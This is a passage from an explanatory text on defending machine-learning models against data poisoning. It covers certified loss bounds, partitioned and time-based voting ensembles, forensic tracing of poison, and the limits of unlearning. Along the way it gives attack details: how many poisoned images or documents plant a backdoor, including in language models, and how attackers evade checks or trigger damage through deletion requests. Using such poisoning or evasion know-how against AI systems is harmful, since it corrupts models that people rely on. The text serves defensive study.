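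Zhu and colleagues tested whether the method would mistake harmless but unfamiliar images for poison by showing a CIFAR-10 model photographs of house numbers. As the older copy got further from the current model, disagreement between the two grew faster for poisoned images than for the house numbers. They also tested an attacker who knew the method. When this attacker limited the disagreement to avoid detection, the final batch reduced an undefended model's accuracy by 5 points instead of 30, so evading the check seems to require giving up most of the sudden damage.

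### Limits on an attacker's progress

A defender can look for a limit on the damage that any sequence of points could cause, instead of trying to catch every poisoned point. Kloft and Laskov did this for the detector described earlier, which accepts points within a fixed radius of a moving centre. Each update takes the same small amount of computation, however many points the detector has already learned from. The limit given earlier, *v*/(1 − *v*) radii for an attacker who supplies a share *v* of the data, assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points.

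A centre that has moved far enough will reject some honest points, which then no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the share of honest points that the detector rejects exceeds a limit α, the operator restores an earlier safe state and switches off learning for a time. The limit on the centre's movement becomes

(*v* + α(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 10% of the data, a false-alarm limit of 0.5% gives 0.117 radii, compared with 0.111 if the detector never rejects honest points.

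They tested the detector on real web requests and 20 kinds of software exploit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the attacker did not need to move it far. An attacker who controlled all the traffic had to replace at most 35% of the 250 training requests, or about 88. Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic could block the attack, because five of the exploits required 5.5% to 9.7% of it and the other 15 required 13% to 15%. In a simulation of an exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

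On a site with a million honest requests a day, these minimum shares amount to roughly 58,000 to 179,000 attack requests. Kloft and Laskov think this would take an attacker a lot of effort on a busy site, but they do not think a traffic limit alone is enough protection. For the false-alarm safeguard, they suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. But a change in honest traffic also raises that rate, and the safeguard would then switch off learning when the detector most needs to adapt.

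*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to calculate such a limit, called a certificate. The attacker sees the model after every update and uses this information to choose the next poisoned point from a permitted set. Each arriving point has a fixed probability ε of being poisoned.

Let θ be the model's current parameters, ℓ(θ) the loss that the attacker wants to raise, and θ′ the parameters after the next update. For any function λ of the parameters, the long-run average loss is at most

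the largest value, over all θ and all permitted poison, of ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

where E stands for the expected value. One can think of λ as a measure of damage stored in the model that has not yet caused errors. The expression adds the current loss to the expected change in stored damage. Over many updates, the changes add up to the difference between the final and initial amounts, which becomes negligible when divided by the number of updates. The average loss therefore cannot exceed the largest one-step total.

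Suppose a model estimates a mean, and each arriving value *x* changes the estimate from θ to (1 − η)θ + η*x*, where η is the learning rate. Clean values average 0, a fraction ε of the values are poisoned, poisoned values can be at most *r*, and the loss is the estimate θ. With λ(θ) = θ/η, the terms containing θ cancel and leave ε*x*, so the average error is at most ε*r*. For example, if 2% of the values are poisoned and none can exceed 10, the average error is at most 0.2, regardless of when the attacker inserts them.

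For harder problems, the defender needs a computer to find a good λ. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions, which let them solve the problem efficiently. They also use the certificate to choose the learning rate and other settings, aiming to balance the loss without an attack against the worst-case loss under one. The defender does this on similar datasets before learning starts, so checking data as they arrive takes no extra work. Unlike RONI, the method doesn't judge individual points.

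Bose and colleagues tested the approach on estimating means in 20 dimensions, with the defence adding random noise to each update. They set the noise using 10 distributions and tested it on 50 others, according to ServiceNow's summary for general readers, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*. The defended estimates were much more accurate under attack than the undefended ones.

They also tested linear classifiers on images and on the helpfulness and correctness of chatbot answers. A larger, pretrained network converted each input into 30 features, and the classifier learned 31 parameters, including a constant term. The defence shrinks all the parameters slightly at every update, which keeps them within a fixed size. In the image tests, with 1% to 5% poison, three kinds of attack always caused less loss than the certified limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, but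 a stronger attack might come closer to the limit.

ServiceNow presents the research as relevant to models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which have billions of parameters or more. Bose and colleagues leave neural networks that learn from human feedback to future work. They suggest that AI systems might help find suitable functions λ. The certificate also limits only the average loss over time, so it could permit a brief collapse between long periods of normal performance. It assumes that the distribution of honest data stays the same, so if that distribution changed, the defender would have to calculate a new certificate.

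## Retraining one part of an ensemble, or only after an attack

The checks in the previous section avoid retraining, but they do not measure how a point affects the finished model. Two other approaches reduce retraining without eliminating it. One splits the training data among many models, so that adding or removing a point affects only one of them. In the other, the defender waits until an attack has visibly succeeded and then looks for the data responsible.

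### A vote among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a partitioned ensemble, DPA for short, that works in four steps:

1. Calculate a hash of each training point, here a whole number that depends only on the point's own content. For an image, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by *k* and use the remainder to assign the point to one of *k* parts.
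3. Train one model on each part.
4. Show each new input to all *k* models and return the label with the most votes.

The hash must depend only on the point itself, because if the defender assigned points to parts in order of arrival, a single inserted point would move every later one to a different part. Training on the same part must also always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the data before training and fix each model's random seed.

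An attacker who inserts one point therefore changes one model, and so at most one vote on any input. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by two. After *r* poisoned points, the lead has fallen by at most 2*r*, so a label that led by more than 2*r* votes still wins.

Suppose 50 models classify a road sign, and 32 vote for "stop", 14 for "give way" and 4 for a speed limit. Eight poisoned points can cut the lead from 18 votes to two, 24 against 22, and the answer is still "stop". A ninth can produce a tie at 23. DPA breaks ties by a fixed order of labels, so the prediction withstands nine points if "stop" comes before "give way" in that order and eight otherwise. Even a unanimous vote withstands at most *k*/2 points, or 25 here.

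Changing an existing point counts as two changes because the altered version may have a different hash, in which case the attacker has removed a point from one model's data and added one to another's.

The guarantee doesn't require trusted data or a validation set, and it covers targeted attacks, which RONI mostly missed. It also covers backdoors in a limited sense. If the lead on an image with a trigger is large enough, the ensemble would have given the same answer without the poison. But the defender never learns which points were poisoned, and a guaranteed answer can still be wrong.

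### Accuracy, protection and training time

More models allow a larger lead, but each model has less data to learn from. The table shows this for handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German road signs. The fifth column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly labelled and guaranteed. The last column is Levine and Feizi's training time per model on a single graphics processor, multiplied by the number of models.

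| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | – | 5.0 hours |
| Road signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
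| Road signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

Digits are easy enough to classify that the combined vote of models trained on 20 images each is correct for 93% of test images, even though each model is right only about half the time. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 reduced both accuracy and protection, because the weaker models disagreed more and the winning label's lead shrank. The nine changes that the 50-model ensemble withstood amount to 0.018% of the training set, far less than the 1% that Nelson and colleagues allowed their attackers.

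The protection is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then share what they learn from the unlabelled images, and only the labels have to be divided among them. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version reached 89% accuracy, and its predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 false labels.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested DPA on a harder task, with 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. They also made each network narrower as the number of networks grew. A network's computation is roughly proportional to the square of its width, so *k* networks with their width divided by √*k* need about as much computation as one full-width network. Training the ensemble took less time than training a single model, but the networks were not wide enough to get the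 full saving when making predictions.

| Models | Training time | Time to label 50,000 images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds | 52.5% |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 29 seconds | 35.9% |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds | 18.3% |

For a busy service, the longer prediction time may matter more than the training time, since it affects every request. The loss of accuracy is even harder to accept. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest useful *k* by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs to do well. A defender can find that number with little compute by training single models on small fractions of the data.

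*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate model needs *n* clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a dataset of *N*, up to a constant factor. If this is right, DPA with the most data-efficient learner already gives close to the best possible guarantee, and further progress requires models that learn from fewer examples.

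An attack can fail even with many more poisoned images than an ensemble is guaranteed to withstand, because changing one model's vote usually takes more than one poisoned image. An ensemble of 16 models can guarantee resistance to at most eight changes to the training data. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor triggered by a black square of 16 by 16 pixels. With 32 poisoned images, the trigger worked on 70% of test images against a single model and on 23% against 16 models, each of which had received only about two of the poisoned images. With 3,843 poisoned images, the attack worked more than 99% of the time against both the single model and the ensemble.

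Souly and colleagues' backdoor in language models worked with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Splitting the corpus among five models might also defend against it, since each model would get only about 50 of the 250. The operator would have to train each model on a fifth of the text and run all five for every request.

### When new data reach every model

If a point is added after training, only the model it is assigned to needs retraining. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, that takes about a minute and a half instead of 75 minutes. The same applies to removing a point, so leave-one-out testing takes 1/*k* of the computation needed to retrain all *k* models each time. Such testing would provide little information, however, because a single point can change at most one vote.

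The saving shrinks quickly when points arrive in batches. A given model escapes a batch of *b* points with probability (1 − 1/*k*)ᵇ, so the expected number of models to retrain is

*k* × [1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ᵇ]

With 50 models, a batch of 10 points reaches about 9 of them, 35 points reach about half, 100 reach 43 and 200 reach 49. In general, with *k* models, a batch of about 0.7*k* points reaches half of them and a batch of 4*k* points reaches nearly all of them.

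An organisation that receives 1,000 messages a week would retrain all 50 models every week. It would need about 1,440 models for half of them to go without retraining, and each model would then learn from about seven messages in a mailbox of 10,000. Retraining one model after each message would take 20 times as much work as retraining the whole ensemble once at the end of the week, because each of the 1,000 updates processes a fiftieth of the mailbox. Immediate updates save work only when fewer than *k* points arrive between the full retrainings they replace.

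Losing this saving does not make DPA expensive, since retraining every part takes about as much work as retraining one undefended filter.

### Splitting the data by time of arrival

New data reach every model only because the hash scatters them. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, assign data by date instead. In each period, such as a month, the defender trains one new model on the data of the last *n* periods, without retraining the older ones, and the newest *k* models vote. If each model learns from a single week of 1,000 messages, a year's training processes 52,000 messages, compared with 1.4 million for a filter that retrains every week on all the mail received so far.

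The guarantee now depends on time, not on the number of poisoned points. An attack that began τ periods ago can have affected only the newest τ models. If 24 monthly models classify a news headline and "politics" leads by 8 votes, an attack that began in the last three months can reduce the lead by at most 6, even if the attacker sent a million headlines. An attack that lasted τ periods and then stopped affects at most τ + *n* − 1 models, because each period's data go into *n* of them.

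This protection assumes that attackers cannot backdate their data. They can still choose when to send it, and they can block an honest item and submit it again later. The assumption is more realistic for a company that records when each message arrives than for one that copies dates from other people's websites.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between 2012 and 2017, in 41 categories. Each model was a small classifier on top of a shared language model already trained by others, so the ensemble needed to run the language model only once per headline. The guarantee does not cover poisoning of the language model itself. With 24 models, each trained on one month of headlines, a sizable share of the predictions provably withstood attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. A single model trained on the latest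 month labelled 54% of headlines correctly, and the ensemble was only slightly less accurate.

Old models make an ensemble slow to adapt when legitimate data change. About half of the models must learn to recognise a new kind of spam before the ensemble does, just as a poisoning attack must corrupt about half of them to succeed. With the headlines, the effect of older data varied by subject. Training a single model on the latest 12 months instead of only the latest month lowered its accuracy on world news from 59% to 26% but raised its accuracy on travel from 52% to 62%.

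An attacker can also defeat the vote by continuing the attack for longer. The gradual attack on the network traffic detector took three weeks to give the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. Against 24 weekly models, the attacker might have to continue for about three months.

### Tracing an attack that has already worked

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) starts from one misclassified input and searches for the training data that caused the error. tRONI and RepT, described earlier, start the same way but examine training examples one at a time. Shan and colleagues test large groups instead, reasoning that an attack usually needs many poisoned examples to work.

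The search divides the training data repeatedly and discards the innocent part:

1. For each training example, calculate how the model's last layer would change if the model had to give every label the same probability on that example. This stands for having learned nothing from it.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters according to these changes.
3. Make a copy of the model and unlearn one cluster, by training the copy to give equal probabilities on that cluster and the usual labels on everything else.
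4. Measure the copy's loss on the misclassified input, with the attacker's label counted as correct. If the loss has not risen, the cluster is innocent, so discard it.
5. Do the same for the other cluster, then divide what remains again, and stop when no more clusters can be discarded.

Removing innocent data should strengthen the attack slightly, because poison then makes up a larger share of the remaining data. In one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the original model's loss on the attacker's label was 0.09 (a probability of about 91%). The loss fell to 0.02 (98%) after unlearning an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 (about 0.1%) after unlearning a poisoned one.

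The difference is so large because the cluster contains most of the poison at once, which avoids masking. The search also needs very few tests. For backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it took an average of 3.2 rounds with two clusters in each, so it required six or seven unlearning runs instead of the 50,001 training runs of leave-one-out.

Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 successful attacks for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. Precision is the share of blamed examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that were found. The times are for one machine with a single graphics processor.

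| Attack | Training examples | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Yellow square, ImageNet | 1.28 million | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Optimised trigger, faces | 2.62 million | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Real eyeglasses as trigger, faces | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Single target, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Single target, ImageNet | 1.28 million | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
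| Backdoor in a malware detector | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

Influence functions reached less than 69% precision and recall on the first of these attacks. On ImageNet, Shan and colleagues gave up on them after 15 days on four processors.

They also tried to defeat their own method, assuming an attacker who knew exactly how it worked and could read all the training data. One tactic was to add harmless examples that filled the gap between the poison and the clean data. With 10,000 of these, precision in the face recognition task fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the backdoor's success rate also fell, from 99.8% to 21%. The other tactics reduced precision and recall by less. An attacker might still find a tactic they did not try.

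An ordinary mistake or an evasion attack can also trigger an investigation. Unlearning either cluster should then disturb the wrong answer, so the search cannot discard anything in its first round and stops. It stopped correctly on all the evasion attacks and ordinary errors that Shan and colleagues tested. However, they warn that an attacker could craft an error that points to an innocent supplier's data, and they recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

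### What the defender has to keep

The defender needs the exact input on which the model failed, the model's answer, the model itself and the complete training data to run the search. To find out who sent the poison, the defender also needs provenance records that the attacker could not have altered.

For a fixed dataset, this is little more than routine good practice, but it is harder for systems that keep learning. A model that changes every few hours may no longer make the mistake when someone reports it, so the operator has to keep the version that did. If a system trains on a sliding window and deletes mail after four weeks, it also deletes the evidence of an attack. If each of the 400 million daily requests to Cursor's Tab model took two kilobytes, including the answer, storing them would take 800 gigabytes a day. An operator could avoid most of that storage by relying on users to supply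 the input when they report an error, but an attacker who benefits from the error will not report it.

### Repairing the model

Once the defender has found the poison, the reliable repair is to retrain the model without it. This takes one training run instead of one per data point, but for a large model a single run may take months. The unlearning that Shan and colleagues used is much faster, so the defender could avoid that delay if the unlearned copy were good enough to deploy.

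In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on GPT-2 trained on film reviews. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, which investigators could not be sure of having in practice, and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. None matched retraining across the different attacks.

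In one experiment, 1,250 poisoned images reduced a classifier's overall accuracy to 70%, and retraining without them restored it to 89%. The simplest repair, continuing to train on the clean images, raised accuracy to 87%. Retraining only the last layers lowered it to 43%, below the poisoned classifier's 70%. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps on the poisoned images, reduced accuracy to chance.

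Continued training usually failed against targeted attacks. Gradient ascent helped against them in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. A defender who chose a method because it had worked on one attack could therefore easily end up with a model that scores well but still responds to the trigger.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two explanations and support them with experiments on simple linear models. Removing poison requires a larger change to the model than removing the same number of random clean examples, so a small compute budget may not be enough. Training on clean data also hardly moves the model in the required direction, as one would expect with a backdoor, since clean images never contain the trigger.

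The usual check for successful unlearning can miss the failure. Researchers use the model's loss on an example to guess whether that example was in the training data, and by this measure most of the methods appeared to work. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a stricter check, in which they added faint random noise to some training images, recorded the noise, and found that the model's gradients still correlated with it after unlearning. In a January 2026 revision, they still conclude that current methods offer limited benefit over retraining.

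Unlearning can still serve as a test despite this. Shan and colleagues only need to know whether the loss on one input goes up or down, and they can discard the copy of the model afterwards. A repair has to restore the model's behaviour on every input, including those nobody has thought to check.

Retraining can also fail if the search misses some of the poison, because the remaining examples can bring the trigger back in the new model (Schoepf, 2024, *Potion*). In the yellow-square attack on ImageNet, 10% of the images were poisoned, so a search with 99.1% recall leaves about 1,150 poisoned images. Wang and Feizi's black-square attack worked 70% of the time with only 32 poisoned images in a dataset of the same size.

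The missed examples may be weaker than average. In the attack with eyeglasses, Shan and colleagues found that removing the poison their search had missed lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for removing an equal number of random poisoned images. But the poison the search had found was still in the training set and could mask the effect of the rest. A better check would be to train on only the clean data and the missed examples, then try the trigger. The defender can try the trigger on the retrained model and search again if the attack still works.

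### Retraining only the affected parts

A partitioned ensemble allows an exact repair without full retraining. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed this in 2021 for cases where people ask a company to delete their data. The company removes the data and retrains only the models that were trained on it, and the result is the same as if the data had never been there.

The formula for new data also gives the number of models to retrain after an attack. If a hash spreads 100 poisoned messages over 50 models, the defender has to retrain about 43 of them. If the defender hashes the sender's account name instead of the message, all 100 messages from one account go to the same model, and retraining that model removes them. The vote guarantee then counts poisoned accounts instead of poisoned messages, so its strength depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. Splitting by date can also limit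 retraining. If each model is trained on one week of data, a three-week attack affects three models.

Attackers can also increase the computation needed for the repair. Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee: they adjust the model approximately, track a bound on the error, and retrain from scratch when the bound exceeds a threshold. *Hard to Forget*, by Marchant and colleagues, points out that such guarantees do not limit the computation. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), in their attack the attacker submits data designed to cause a large error on removal. When the attacker then requests its deletion, the system has to retrain more often and loses the promised saving in computation.

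Deleting data can even trigger an attack. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who sends poisoned points together with others that cancel their effect. The model behaves normally until the company deletes the second group at the attacker's request. Screening the combined data on arrival would find almost nothing wrong, and the deletion would cause the damage even if the company retrained the model perfectly.

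### The harm done before detection

Waiting for an attack saves a great deal of computation, because the defender does the work once per incident instead of once per arriving point. In the earlier example, screening 10,000 records a day took 500 machine-hours a day, or 15,000 a month. Suppose one attack succeeds each month, and tracing it and retraining the model take 100 machine-hours. At $2 per machine-hour, waiting saves almost $30,000 a month.

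The defender has to weigh this cost against the harm that screening would prevent. If screening stopped every attack, it would be worth paying for whenever an attack would do more than $30,000 of damage. But the calibrated version of RONI rejected at most a quarter of the messages in focused attacks. If screening stopped one attack in four, the average attack would have to do more than about $120,000 of damage to justify the cost. A misfiled newsletter does far less damage than that, but a malicious program that gets past a hospital's malware detector could easily do more.

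The calculation also assumes that somebody notices the attack. A dictionary attack on a spam filter produces complaints within hours. But when the crooked contractor's messages send a rival's bid to the spam folder, the rival may conclude that it lost, and then nobody investigates. A backdoor can stay unused for years, and the attacker may need to use it only once.

Wang and Feizi suggest combining the two approaches. If the newest models can never outvote the older ones, an attacker has to keep sending poison for months before it takes effect, which gives the defender more time to find it. Tracing could then remove each attack soon after it succeeds, and the attacker would have to start again.
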